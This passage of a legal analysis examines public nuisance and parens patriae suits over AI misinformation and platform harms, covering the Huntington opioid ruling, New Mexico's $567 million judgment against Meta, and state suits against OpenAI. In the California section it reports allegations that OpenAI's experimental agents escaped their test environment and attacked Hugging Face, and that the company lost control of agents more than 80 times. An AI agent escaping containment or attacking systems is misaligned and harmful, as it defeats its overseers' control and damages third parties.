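The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025). By 2017, more than a tenth of the nearly 150,000 people in Huntington and surrounding Cabell County were or had been addicted to opioids. The city and county sued the three largest American distributors for sending pharmacies far more pills than patients could legitimately need. Federal rules required the distributors to report suspicious orders. Between 2007 and 2011, one distributor logged 775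 orders over its own limit from a single pharmacy and reported 16 of them.

The trial judge ruled for the distributors in 2022. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the sale of drugs and that doctors and pharmacists, not the distributors, had caused the harm. He also rejected the local governments' proposed 15-year, $2.5 billion plan for treatment and prevention. West Virginia's highest court declined to say whether its law covered the claim, so the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to predict the answer. It found nothing in the state's law that excluded products. It also held that the choices of doctors and pharmacists would not excuse the distributors if they were foreseeable, and that abatement can include money for repairing a harmful condition. The court did not find the distributors liable, but sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider the evidence.

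Corporate defense lawyers objected to the ruling at once. In Holland & Knight's *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim* (2025), the litigator Eric Alexander argues that federal judges should not create new state-law claims or remedies without guidance from the state's highest court. *The Fourth Circuit Supercharges Public Nuisance Litigation in West Virginia and Beyond* (Abney and Kalas, 2025) describes earlier attempts to extend the doctrine as mostly unsuccessful. The ruling is only persuasive authority outside West Virginia, since each state decides the scope of its own nuisance law.

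### The dispute over the doctrine's limits

Critics complain that the definition has no boundary. In a 1993 asbestos case, another federal appeals court warned that public nuisance could become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". A claimant who cannot prove a defect, or who has sued too late, could call the product a nuisance and avoid the ordinary rules. The American Law Institute took a similar view in 2020, when its *Restatement (Third)* on economic harm excluded claims over products from public nuisance and left them to products liability law.

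Thomas Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, made a deeper objection in 2011, arguing that public nuisance is not a tort at all. In his view it resembles a prosecution, because officials bring it to protect rights that belong to the public, so courts should let legislatures decide what counts as a nuisance. The paint companies made a version of this argument in California, where a 2001 bill to declare certain lead hazards a public nuisance had failed. The appeals court answered that a failed bill is weak evidence of what legislators wanted, and that no statute had forbidden nuisance suits over lead.

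Kendrick, the doctrine's best-known defender, points out that it covered products centuries ago, since a guide from the 1660s listed butchers, bakers and brewers who sold unfit food among common nuisances. She also relies on the ordinary tort principle that someone who creates a risk has a duty to deal with it, and argues that when the risk falls on the public as well as on particular people, the public should have a claim. She concedes that public nuisance predates modern regulation and would not be anyone's first choice today, but argues that it is a useful supplement when regulators fail or companies deceive them. She thinks courts should judge case by case whether a suit would help or undermine regulation.

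While other defenders want to read "public right" broadly, *When Products Interfere* (Maury, 2026) focuses on interference. It surveys the product cases, identifies three forms of it, and asks when each is unreasonable, considering both its costs and benefits and whether the conduct wrongs people. This is a promising answer to the complaint about boundaries, because it gives judges something more definite to examine than the size of the harm. It would help less with a claim about information, where the main doubt is whether any common right exists.

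### Accurate information as a common right

None of the lead-paint or opioid decisions recognises a public right to accurate information. Even the California court, which took the broadest view of public rights, was protecting children from physical poisoning. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* lists public nuisance as a possible ground for holding AI developers liable for large-scale harm. However, a claim over a cyberattack that shut down a water supply would be much closer to the decided cases than one over false answers.

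Older sources offer some support for treating false information as a nuisance. Blackstone classed eavesdroppers as a nuisance partly because of the tales they spread, though he was concerned with peace among neighbours, not with what the public knew. In 1975, the English Court of Appeal accepted that a telephoned bomb hoax could be a public nuisance, but quashed the caller's conviction because the hoax had affected too few people. Because a bomb hoax also threatens safety, the case does not establish a right to the truth.

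Scholars have applied the idea of nuisance to digital harms more readily than courts have. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2017 that companies should have a public duty to avoid what he called "algorithmic nuisance". A company that uses algorithms to judge and influence people, he argued, can harm society as a whole, much as a factory does with smoke. In 2019, Omri Ben-Shahar compared harmful uses of data, including election manipulation, to pollution, but he mainly proposed using the tools of environmental regulation. These arguments for extending the law do not bind judges.

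The strongest authority against the claim is the Restatement itself, which distinguishes common rights from the individual right not to be defrauded. A voter misled by a chatbot looks more like a victim of deception than like someone who has lost a common right, such as the right to fish. A 2005 decision by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also weighs against the claim. Prosecutors alleged that Anthony Rimmington had posted 538 racist packages to people around the country. The judges held that this could not be a public nuisance because the recipients had suffered separate injuries rather than a common one. An assistant that gives a different answer in each private conversation is in much the same position.

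The river example gives different results in the three test cases. In the fake-call case, a state could argue that the caller obstructed the way to the polls, much as someone might block a road. Each voter's right to vote is her own, but the state can add that the public shares an interest in an election without organised obstruction. The interference would be easy to call unreasonable, because statutes already forbid deceiving people out of voting. By the time a court hears the case, though, the only thing left to abate may be the risk that the caller will do it again.

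In the wrong-answers case, a state would probably rely on *ConAgra* and argue that voting information, like housing, is something the whole community needs even though people use it privately. It would also have to show conduct comparable to the paint companies' promotion. A company's conduct would be fairly comparable if it advertised its assistant as a reliable guide to voting while its own tests showed that one answer in eight was false. A company that offered a general assistant and told users to check with election officials would be more like a manufacturer that had failed to prevent a misuse. The assistant's usefulness would also count in the company's favour, since most of the answers are right.

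The flooded-source case looks most like the poisoned river, because anyone may read Wikipedia and the errors affect every reader. But the law gives the public a right to fish in a navigable river, while people read Wikipedia because a private foundation lets them. The foundation could close the site without violating anyone's rights, so it is hard to see how a user who makes the site worse could violate a common right. A state would have a stronger claim if the source were one that the law requires officials to provide, such as a register of polling places.

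The AI developer's link to the harm is also weaker when users paste unreliable text into Wikipedia. In 2004, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's nuisance claim against the gun industry and doubted that the public has a right to be free from the risk that some people will misuse a lawful product. Under *Huntington*, by contrast, foreseeable acts by others do not automatically excuse a supplier, and AI companies can foresee this use of their products. But the opioid distributors in *Huntington* had a legal duty to watch for suspicious orders. Without a comparable duty on AI developers, the case gives a state's claim much less support.

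If a court did recognise the right, *ConAgra* would solve much of the problem of proof, because a state would not have to identify any misled reader or show which company's model wrote a given sentence. In the earlier example, where editors could repair an encyclopedia for $2 million, the judge could order the responsible companies to pay that sum into a supervised fund, with each liable for the full amount. A county that had already spent $50,000 on letters correcting a false deadline could not recover that money in the same suit, because the fund would cover only future work.

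The First Amendment would remain an obstacle. The paint companies argued that their advertisements were protected speech, but the California court rejected this because the advertisements misleadingly implied that lead paint was safe indoors. It also noted that the order required the companies to pay for repairs and did not restrict their speech. A state that sued over misleading advertisements for an AI assistant could use both points, but the first would not help in a suit over the assistant's answers, which are not advertising.

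A legislature could supply part of the missing authority. Parliament declared lotteries and fireworks public nuisances, and in California, a claimant need not prove that something is unreasonable if a statute declares it a nuisance. A state could pass such a law for false statements about when, where and how to vote, and limit it to companies that knew of an error and failed to correct it. That would answer Merrill's objection that judges were inventing the rule. A court would still have to decide whether the law was narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment.

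## Public nuisance claims against Meta and OpenAI

On August 6, 2026, a state judge in Santa Fe ruled that Facebook and Instagram had helped create a public nuisance in New Mexico. He ordered their owner, Meta, to pay $567 million towards abating it. Florida had already sued OpenAI for public nuisance in June, and California did so in November. The New Mexico judge had to decide whether a private online service can violate a public right, and what to do when other companies share the blame. A claim about public knowledge would raise the same questions, though none of these cases is mainly about elections or reliable information.

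### Two trials in New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. The case concerned the sexual exploitation of children through Meta's platforms and the platforms' effect on teenagers' mental health. Judge Bryan Biedscheid divided it into two trials.

In the first, from February 2 to March 24, 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the Unfair Practices Act, the state's consumer protection law, by misdescribing its platforms or omitting their risks. Biedscheid told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They counted 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The count did not depend on whether any of them had been harmed.

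Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury in the second trial, from May 4 to 22. He ruled on it in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) and found that the state had a youth mental health crisis. Major depressive episodes among its young people had more than doubled in about a decade, and the adolescent suicide rate was 31 percent higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013.

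Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. He also estimated that 26 percent of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had those symptoms without it. He drew on the medical literature and a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, and adjusted for the other influences that the survey recorded.

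A depressed teenager who sued alone on these figures would lose, like the individual voter in the earlier example of 3,000 diverted votes, because 26 percent is well short of the more-likely-than-not standard. The state could use the same figures because it did not have to show which teenagers belonged to the 26 percent.

The evidence had weaknesses, and another judge could reasonably have found the case closer. Ward measured the effect of social media as a whole, not of Meta's platforms in particular, and an adjusted survey cannot rule out influences it did not record. Three of Meta's experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm. Biedscheid thought their approach too narrow and preferred to weigh the research together with the testimony of doctors, teachers and state officials.

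The evidence about what Meta knew was stronger. Witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling were "addictive-like". In a 2019 internal document, Meta staff reported that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers.

### How harm from a private app became public

Meta argued that its platforms are private and that New Mexico's nuisance cases had involved shared physical resources, such as a river crossing and a town's air and groundwater. It also warned against treating many individual injuries as one public injury. Its lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory to explain the limits of the doctrine. They said a court can make the owner stop the emissions and cure the existing harm, but cannot demolish the factory or make the owner treat unrelated illnesses far into the future.

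Biedscheid accepted the comparison and applied it to Meta. In his version, the platforms are the factory, and the posts and advertisements are what it produces. The pollution is the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children, which spreads from the platforms to families and public institutions. He relied on evidence about three kinds of institution:

- **Schools.** Every superintendent in the state had reported that social media was a problem, and school staff named Instagram more than any other platform.
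- **Health services.** A psychiatrist testified that children in crisis slept in emergency room hallways while they waited for a psychiatric bed.
- **Police.** Meta sent reports of suspected child exploitation without having a person review them. Officers therefore needed a warrant before they could open about 75 percent of them, and a police commander called most of the reports "junk tips".

This reasoning has no obvious limit, since almost any widespread injury burdens hospitals and the police. Drunk driving burdens both, but few lawyers would call every brewer a public nuisance. The limits must therefore come mostly from the requirements that the conduct be unreasonable and contribute substantially to the harm.

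As a second, broader ground, Biedscheid held that a nuisance need not involve land or a public resource if it injures the health, safety or welfare of the whole community. His main authority was *State ex rel. Marron v. Compere* (1940), in which New Mexico's Supreme Court held that the state could seek an injunction against an unskilled man practising medicine. The man endangered the people he treated, though he had not obstructed a road or polluted a river. Oklahoma's highest court had taken a narrower view of nuisance when it threw out the opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

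### Other companies and other causes

New Mexico's teenagers use several platforms, and Meta's are not the most popular. In a 2024 national survey, 73 percent of teenagers used YouTube daily, 57 percent used TikTok, 50 percent used Instagram and 20 percent used Facebook. The state's representative testified that criminals mostly use Snapchat for sextortion, in which they threaten to publish intimate pictures of a child. Poverty, violence and family trouble also damage young people's mental health.

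Other causes of the harm did not excuse Meta. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, a cause need not be the only one if it is a significant link to the harm. Biedscheid also followed the substantial-factor test in *ConAgra*, the California lead-paint decision. For the background causes, he borrowed the "eggshell plaintiff" rule from injury law, under which a defendant who hurts an unusually fragile person must answer for the full injury. New Mexico's children were already at greater risk than children in some other states, but under this rule that did not reduce Meta's liability.

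On the payment, however, he departed from *ConAgra*, which had made each paint company liable for the whole fund. He ordered Meta to abate the nuisance only "to the extent of its contribution" and reduced the payment to reflect its market share. He did so for fairness, although Meta had not proposed how to divide responsibility.

### Section 230 and the consumer law verdict

Meta also claimed immunity under Section 230. Biedscheid rejected the defence because the state was suing over the design of the platforms, not over particular posts. He found no binding precedent and relied on decisions from elsewhere, including *Lemmon*, *Anderson* and a 2025 Nevada ruling that let that state sue TikTok over addictive features.

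The jury's verdict helped the state show that Meta's conduct was unreasonable, because breaking a statute can make an interference unreasonable and the jury had found 75,000 violations. Biedscheid did not decide whether the verdict alone would have been enough, since he thought the state had also proved unreasonableness in other ways. The order of the trials still suggests that a state could first win a consumer protection verdict over what a company told its users, then use it as evidence that the wider harm is a nuisance.

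### The fund

The state had asked for about $3.7 billion for a 15-year plan. Biedscheid awarded $567 million on top of the $375 million in civil penalties, so Meta owes $942 million in all. He found no New Mexico court that had set up an abatement fund before. He relied on *ConAgra*, the Fourth Circuit's opioid ruling in *Huntington*, and a 1974 case in which the state's Supreme Court let a judge order a city to install new water lines after its sewage plant had contaminated wells.

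| Purpose | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million | Clinical and behavioural health programmes and staff, but no new hospitals or clinics |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million | Finding young people who need help |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million | Media campaigns, lessons in schools and materials for paediatricians |
| Referral and coordination | $15 million | Connecting young people to services |
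| Implementation and evaluation | $9 million | Setting up and overseeing the spending, mostly at the start |

Biedscheid awarded less than the state requested mainly because he shortened the plan from 15 years to five, reduced the amount to reflect Meta's market share, and excluded the cost of buildings. He shortened the plan because abatement covers only present harm and highly probable risks, and a 15-year plan would have treated harm that did not yet exist. If the state's costs had been spread evenly, five years would have cost about $1.2 billion, and the other two reductions would then have cut that by a little over half. The ruling gives neither the market share he used nor the calculation, so the total is hard to check.

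Meta must also change its platforms in New Mexico for five years. For users under 18, it must stop most push notifications at night and during school hours, hide counts of "likes" by default and limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. It may not recommend these users' accounts to adults they are not connected to. It must show all users regular notices that link to safety information, and the state must approve the wording.

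One order directly concerning AI requires Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with New Mexico users under 18. At trial, Meta expressed surprise that people did not use the chatbots as instructed. Biedscheid replied that such misuse was foreseeable, and that Meta's own evidence showed how hard teenagers worked to get around its safety tools.

### What the judge refused

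The state wanted strict age checks. Biedscheid agreed that knowing users' ages was "the key" to protecting them, but he refused most of what the state asked for. A federal children's privacy law restricts the collection of personal information from children under 13 without a parent's consent, even to find out how old they are. Phone companies and app stores could share age data, but they were not parties to the case. Strict checks on Meta alone would also have sent teenagers to its competitors. He noted that Britain, the European Union and Australia had dealt with the problem through legislation, and concluded that legislators and regulators should set age rules for the whole industry. For Meta, he adopted the company's milder proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient".

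He gave similar reasons for not restricting autoplay, infinite scrolling or recommendation algorithms. He had found that these features contribute to addictive use, but they determine how people see other users' posts, so orders against them would risk violating the First Amendment and Section 230. Such orders would also put Meta at a disadvantage against companies that use the same features. He was willing to restrict push notifications and "like" counts because they have less to do with content.

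The state also asked for an independent monitor. He refused because the state had not defined what the monitor would measure. He reasoned that a pollution monitor reports whether a known chemical exceeds a known limit, but this monitor would have decided both what to measure and what limits to apply, and might have told the company what to make.

### Grounds for an appeal

The order's five-year term pauses while an appeal is pending, provided that Meta posts a bond to secure the judgment. The order is a trial court's ruling, so it does not bind other courts, and New Mexico's appeals courts could reject any part of it.

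Meta's best argument is probably that the state has added up private injuries and called the total a public right. Biedscheid's answer relies on the burden to schools, hospitals and police, and on a 1940 case about a man who practised medicine without the necessary skill. An appeals court could accept his findings of fact and still hold that they do not amount to a public nuisance. Both sides could challenge the unexplained reduction for market share, the state by arguing that *ConAgra* allows no reduction and Meta by arguing that its share should be smaller.

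### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, he described the suit as the first of its kind by a state. Public nuisance is the last of ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Most of the others concern deceptive marketing, negligence, defective design or the collection of children's data.

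The nuisance count relies on the conduct alleged in the other nine counts. The state defines a public nuisance as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, and says that OpenAI has injured the public's right to "health, safety, and peace". It alleges that the company knew or should have known that ChatGPT's design would encourage self-harm, violence, eating disorders, addiction to AI and cognitive decline. Much of the supporting material concerns deaths, including those in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

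The state uses false information from chatbots to argue that OpenAI deceived consumers about the quality of its product, not as the public injury. Under a heading that calls ChatGPT unreliable, the complaint cites the European broadcasters' audit and alleges that about 45 percent of chatbots' answers about world events contain errors. That overstates the result, because the figure includes accurate answers with bad citations. The complaint also gives examples of conspiracy theories and bad tax advice, and describes lawyers who filed briefs that cited invented cases. The nuisance count does not mention elections or a right to accurate information.

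Of the harms alleged in the count, cognitive decline is the closest to an epistemic harm. Florida cites research suggesting that students who rely on chatbots reason less well, and quotes an education researcher who fears that children are not learning to tell truth from fiction. If enough people lacked that skill, the public would be worse at finding out what is true. But Florida pleads cognitive decline as an injury to users' health, which fits existing nuisance cases much better than a claim about knowledge would.

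Florida asks the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance. It also wants damages, money to abate the nuisance, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, and orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. None of the requested orders would specifically require ChatGPT to give more accurate answers. No trial has tested the allegations.

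### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, four days after the nonprofits sued several AI developers. He relies on the state's nuisance law and on the Unfair Competition Law, which the nonprofits also used. As attorney general, he does not have to show that he lost money, so he avoids the nonprofits' standing problem.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to Bonta, the company has admitted to his office that it lost control of its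 agents more than 80 times during testing. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removes some safeguards from its models during experiments and had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape.

Bonta describes the public harm as a danger to everyone who depends on computers connected to the internet. He argues that governments, businesses and ordinary people should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. His opening allegations touch on public knowledge once, when he says that OpenAI's agents also attacked informational websites that are "trusted and valuable resources for the public". He objects there to the break-in, not to any effect on what readers believe. If an agent had altered the text of such a site, the state could have argued that the agent damaged a shared source of information. Unlike a user who pastes bad text into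 Wikipedia, the agent would have belonged to one company.

Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and an order that OpenAI change its business practices. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is unlikely to be a defence to the nuisance claim, because the California decision in *ConAgra* did not excuse a company just because others had also contributed. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that the company also said it had improved its safety measures since the summer. Those improvements could matter more, because a court can abate only a danger that continues. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due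 in early December.

### The New Mexico ruling and wrong answers about voting

Suppose New Mexico sued the company behind the assistant in the wrong-answers case. Like Meta, the company would be a single operator that controls its product's design and has records of how people use it. The state could also rely on *Compere*, where the unskilled man advised his patients separately, much as a chatbot answers one user at a time, and the court still saw a danger to the whole community. This is a good reply to the objection that separate private conversations cannot add up to a public nuisance. The argument is weaker here because a wrong registration deadline threatens a person's vote rather than their life, so *Compere* would better support a claim over dangerous medical answers.

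The consumer law verdict would be the easiest part to repeat. If the company had advertised the assistant as reliable on voting while its own tests showed otherwise, a jury could count the people who used it because they did not know its error rate. At $5,000 each, 40,000 such users would mean a $200 million penalty. The state would not have to prove that any of them believed a wrong answer or missed an election. The claim would also raise fewer First Amendment problems because it would be about advertising.

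It would be harder to show a burden on public institutions. The burden would most likely fall on county election offices, which have to take calls from confused voters and deal with people who turn up at the wrong place. If wrong answers caused 6,000 extra ten-minute calls, staff would lose 1,000 hours. That is a real burden, but it is small compared with the strain on hospitals that Biedscheid described, and the state would need officials to record why people were calling. Florida's complaint contains a better-documented example from the courts. A Florida appeals court judge has said that filings with AI misuse have increased, and courts must spend time checking for cases that do not exist.

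Ward could count patients because New Mexico had surveyed its students' health for years, which let him compare students who used social media heavily with those who did not. States do not run similar surveys of what voters know about registration rules, so the wrong-answers case has no equivalent count.

The state might not need such a count to get an injunction. Biedscheid held that even without Ward's percentages, he would have found harm to be the "highly probable result" of Meta's design, and New Mexico courts can act on a threat before the damage occurs. If a popular assistant gives the wrong deadline in September, it is highly probable that some voters will miss the real one in October. A state that sued immediately could seek a correction before the deadline passed. But it would have to show a danger to a considerable number of people, and a few mistaken voters would not be enough.

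The remedy would raise the free speech problem again. Biedscheid could reduce the harm from Meta's platforms without touching what anyone posted, for example by ordering notifications switched off at night. In the wrong-answers case, the harm comes from what the answers say, so an order to correct them would directly regulate content. Biedscheid was prepared to restrict what an AI system tells its users in his order on sexualised chatbot conversations. But that order protects children from sexual material, where governments have more freedom to act, and he did not discuss the First Amendment in that part of the ruling. It would be safer to model an order on his disclosure measures and require the assistant to show its error rate or link to the official election site, though the company could still object that this compels it to speak.

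### The New Mexico ruling and flooded sources

Thousands of people paste generated text into Wikipedia, so the nuisance has no single source, and the foundation that runs the site is a victim of it. Meta chose which accounts Instagram recommended to whom, whereas an AI developer does not choose what its users copy into Wikipedia. A state would have to argue that developers contributed to the nuisance by supplying a tool they knew people would use in this way. Biedscheid's broad view of contribution leaves room for that argument, but the evidence against Meta concerned features that the company itself designed and operated.

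His theory would also fit poorly because volunteers do most of the work of checking Wikipedia, and his findings on public resources concerned schools, hospitals and police. AI assistants' answers spread the errors beyond the site, but a state would still need to trace them to costs that a public institution had to bear.

Two parts of the ruling would help the state. Under the eggshell rule, a company could not escape liability by arguing that the source was already fragile, as some language editions of Wikipedia were long before chatbots. The harm also continues, since a false sentence stays in an article until somebody removes it. A judge could therefore order a fund to pay for repairs. The reduction for market share would make that fund harder to fill. If repairs cost $2 million and one developer's share was 40 percent, it would owe $800,000, and the state would have to sue the other developers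 for the rest. The state would also need some way to estimate each share, since edits seldom show which tool the user relied on.

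## Suits by states on behalf of their residents (parens patriae)

New Mexico, Florida and California brought their nuisance claims in their own courts under their own laws. A state can also sue in federal court over damage to its residents' general well-being, even if the state itself has lost almost nothing. This doctrine, called parens patriae (Latin for "parent of the country"), directly addresses the standing problem because a government that represents everyone doesn't need to find a particular victim. But it gives the state only a right to be heard, and the state must still name a law that the defendant broke. Attorneys general who sue technology companies therefore often use consumer protection statutes.

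### The interests a state can defend

*Parens patriae* originally referred to the English king's duty to look after children and people with mental disabilities. American courts now use the phrase differently, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Alfred L. Snapp & Son, Inc. v. Puerto Rico* (1982) by comparing the kinds of interest a state can have.

Suppose a caller uses fake recordings to keep people from voting. The state has a sovereign interest in enforcing its election code, so it can prosecute him. It has a proprietary interest, as any employer would, in the wages it paid staff to answer confused voters. It also has a quasi-sovereign interest in the well-being of its residents, which arguably includes being able to vote without being deceived. Only this last interest supports a parens patriae suit. If the state sued only to win compensation for one voter who stayed home, it would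 be a nominal party standing in for her, and a federal court would dismiss the case.

The idea grew out of pollution that crossed state borders. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907), Georgia sued two companies in the U.S. Supreme Court because sulphurous fumes from their works in Tennessee were destroying forests, orchards and crops in five Georgia counties. The state owned very little of the damaged land, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that it could sue because a state has its own stake in the land and air inside its borders, whoever owns the property. He reasoned that when the states joined the Union, they gave up the power to stop such nuisances by force but kept the right to go to court.

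Holmes also gave Georgia an advantage over private plaintiffs. Georgia could insist on an injunction even if the monetary damage was small, and it could decide for itself whether closing the works would do its citizens more harm than good. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Georgia should win, but objected to any principle that would not also apply to a private person. Justices still disagreed about this a century later.

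### The *Snapp* test

*Snapp* concerned the 1978 apple harvest. Federal law required growers to offer jobs to American workers, including Puerto Ricans, before hiring foreigners. Puerto Rico alleged that Virginia growers had turned its workers away or soon dismissed them in favour of Jamaicans. Of the 420 Puerto Ricans who reached Virginia's orchards, fewer than 30 still had work three weeks later. The trial judge dismissed the suit because only 787 temporary jobs were at stake, while Puerto Rico had almost three million people.

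The Supreme Court disagreed, with no dissent. It held that a state must have an interest apart from those of particular private parties, and that the harm must reach a sufficiently substantial part of its population. Injury to an identifiable group of residents is not enough, but the Court set no minimum share and told judges to consider indirect effects. It also helps if the injury is one the state would probably try to address by passing a law. Puerto Rico met the test because discrimination against some of its workers stigmatised the rest, and because it had an interest in its residents' full participation in a federal employment programme.

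The remedy is usually an injunction. Puerto Rico did not ask for damages, and in *Hawaii v. Standard Oil* (1972) the Court had refused to let a state recover damages under federal antitrust law for harm to its general economy. In 1976, Congress let state attorneys general sue for the money their residents had lost to antitrust violations such as price-fixing. They may prove the total by statistical sampling, without proving each person's claim. No similar federal statute covers false information, but this one is a useful model because the same approach would remove much of the difficulty that individual voters would have in proving causation.

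### The high point and the retreat

The states' greatest success came in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2007) let Massachusetts challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency argued that climate change harms everyone, so nobody has standing to sue over it. The five-justice majority held that a widely shared harm can still be concrete, and that courts should give states "special solicitude" when deciding whether they may sue. Chief Justice John Roberts accused the majority of inventing a new doctrine.

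Massachusetts v. EPA offers limited support for a claim about public knowledge. Massachusetts owned much of the coast that the rising sea was eroding, and Congress had given it a right to challenge the agency's decision. A state that sued because AI-generated text had flooded an encyclopedia its residents read would have no similar damage to its own property and no comparable statute.

The Court was much less receptive to states in *United States v. Texas* (2023). Texas and Louisiana argued that the Biden administration was arresting too few immigrants and that this cost them money. The Court held 8–1 that they lacked standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a footnote that a state's claim "can become more attenuated" when it rests only on a federal law's indirect effects on state budgets. E&E News' *Supreme Court takes aim at Mass. v. EPA in immigration ruling* describes another footnote,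 in which he put the climate decision to one side while acknowledging that some people disagree with it.

Commentators differ on how much of the states' special solicitude survives. The Regulatory Review's *Standing and Vacatur in U.S v. Texas* (2023) suggests that the ruling may signal its end. Legal Planet's *State Government Standing and Environmental Law* (2023) distinguishes the two cases because states keep a sovereign interest in their territory. Howe on the Court's *Texas and Louisiana lack right to challenge Biden immigration policy, court rules* (2023) notes that Kavanaugh described the holding as a narrow one about the government's discretion over enforcement. A suit against an AI company would not involve that discretion, but the company would probably quote the footnote on indirect costs if a state based its standing on the cost of extra calls to its election offices.

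A state also can't sue the federal government as parens patriae. The Supreme Court said so in 1923, repeated it in *Snapp*, and applied the rule again in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), when Texas challenged a federal law on the adoption of Native American children. The Court reasons that the United States itself represents citizens in their dealings with the federal government. If a federal agency's chatbot gave Georgians a false registration deadline, Georgia would need an injury of its own to sue.

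### Honest elections and reliable information

New York has already used the doctrine in a case much like the fake-call case, though without AI. On August 26, 2020, two conservative operatives, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, had a recorded message sent to more than 85,000 phone numbers, about 5,500 of them in New York. It falsely warned that police would use mail-in voting records to track down people with old warrants, and that debt collectors would use the records too. A civil rights coalition and several voters sued. New York Attorney General Letitia James joined them as parens patriae, arguing in her *Complaint in Intervention* (2021) that the right to vote is a fundamental part of New Yorkers' well-being.

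*Republican operatives to pay $1.25 million for robocalls threatening Black voters* (Chiacu, 2024) reports that a federal judge found the two men liable in March 2023. The case doesn't settle how far parens patriae extends, because individual voters were also plaintiffs and statutes already prohibited voter intimidation. The case also had an identifiable victim, as Our Time Press' *AG James Secures Relief from Conspiracy Theorists* reports that one recipient was so distressed that he withdrew his voter registration.

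An interest in honest elections should still pass the *Snapp* test. The 5,500 numbers called were about 0.03 percent of New York's population, nearly the same share as the 787 jobs were of Puerto Rico's. The calls also affected people who never received one, because a suppressed vote changes the count for everybody. States regularly pass laws against deceiving voters, which the Court suggested is a sign of a quasi-sovereign interest.

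A state would have a harder time suing to protect reliable information in general. *Snapp* helps to some extent, because the Court accepted a harm that was neither physical nor mainly economic and that spread well beyond the people directly involved. But *Snapp* also suggests that judges ask whether the state would address the harm by legislation, and the First Amendment prevents states from outlawing most false statements. An attorney general who sued over the general accuracy of chatbots would therefore be claiming an interest that the legislature could not protect directly. False statements about when and how to vote are different, since states probably can forbid deliberate ones. In the wrong-answers case, the state would probably have standing but would still have to find a law that covers an honest mistake. In the flooded-source case, even standing is doubtful.

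### Civil penalties without a victim

Every state has a consumer protection statute that forbids deceptive business practices. An attorney general who enforces one in state court is defending the state's sovereign interest in having its laws obeyed, so she doesn't need parens patriae and often doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. Companies usually prefer federal court, but they can't move these cases there on the ground that the parties are citizens of different states, because a state isn't a citizen of any state. In *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court also refused to treat a state's suit over screen prices as a "mass action", a type of case that companies can move to federal court.

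The penalty is usually the number of violations multiplied by an amount per violation, up to a statutory maximum. In the election case, The Independent's *New York attorney general accuses Jacob Wohl of using robocalls* reports a possible penalty of up to $500 for each of about 5,500 calls, or $2.75 million in total. The men eventually accepted a $1 million judgment, which would rise to $1.25 million if they failed to pay at least $105,000 by the end of 2024.

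Violations are harder to count for an advertisement than for a phone call, and the counting method can greatly change the maximum penalty. In 1973, in a case about salesmen who lied to sell encyclopedias, the California Supreme Court held that judges should count the people who heard the lies, not the number of lies each person heard. Six years later, a California appeals court held that a false newspaper advertisement is at least one violation, plus one for each person who read it or responded to it.

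Suppose a company tells Californians on a web page that its assistant is reliable on voting, although the company's own tests show otherwise. California's Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation.

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The web page | 1 | $2,500 |
| Subscribers who received a false answer about voting | 2,400 | $6 million |
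| Subscribers who asked about voting | 20,000 | $50 million |
| People who subscribed after reading the page | 60,000 | $150 million |
| Everyone who read the page | 300,000 | $750 million |

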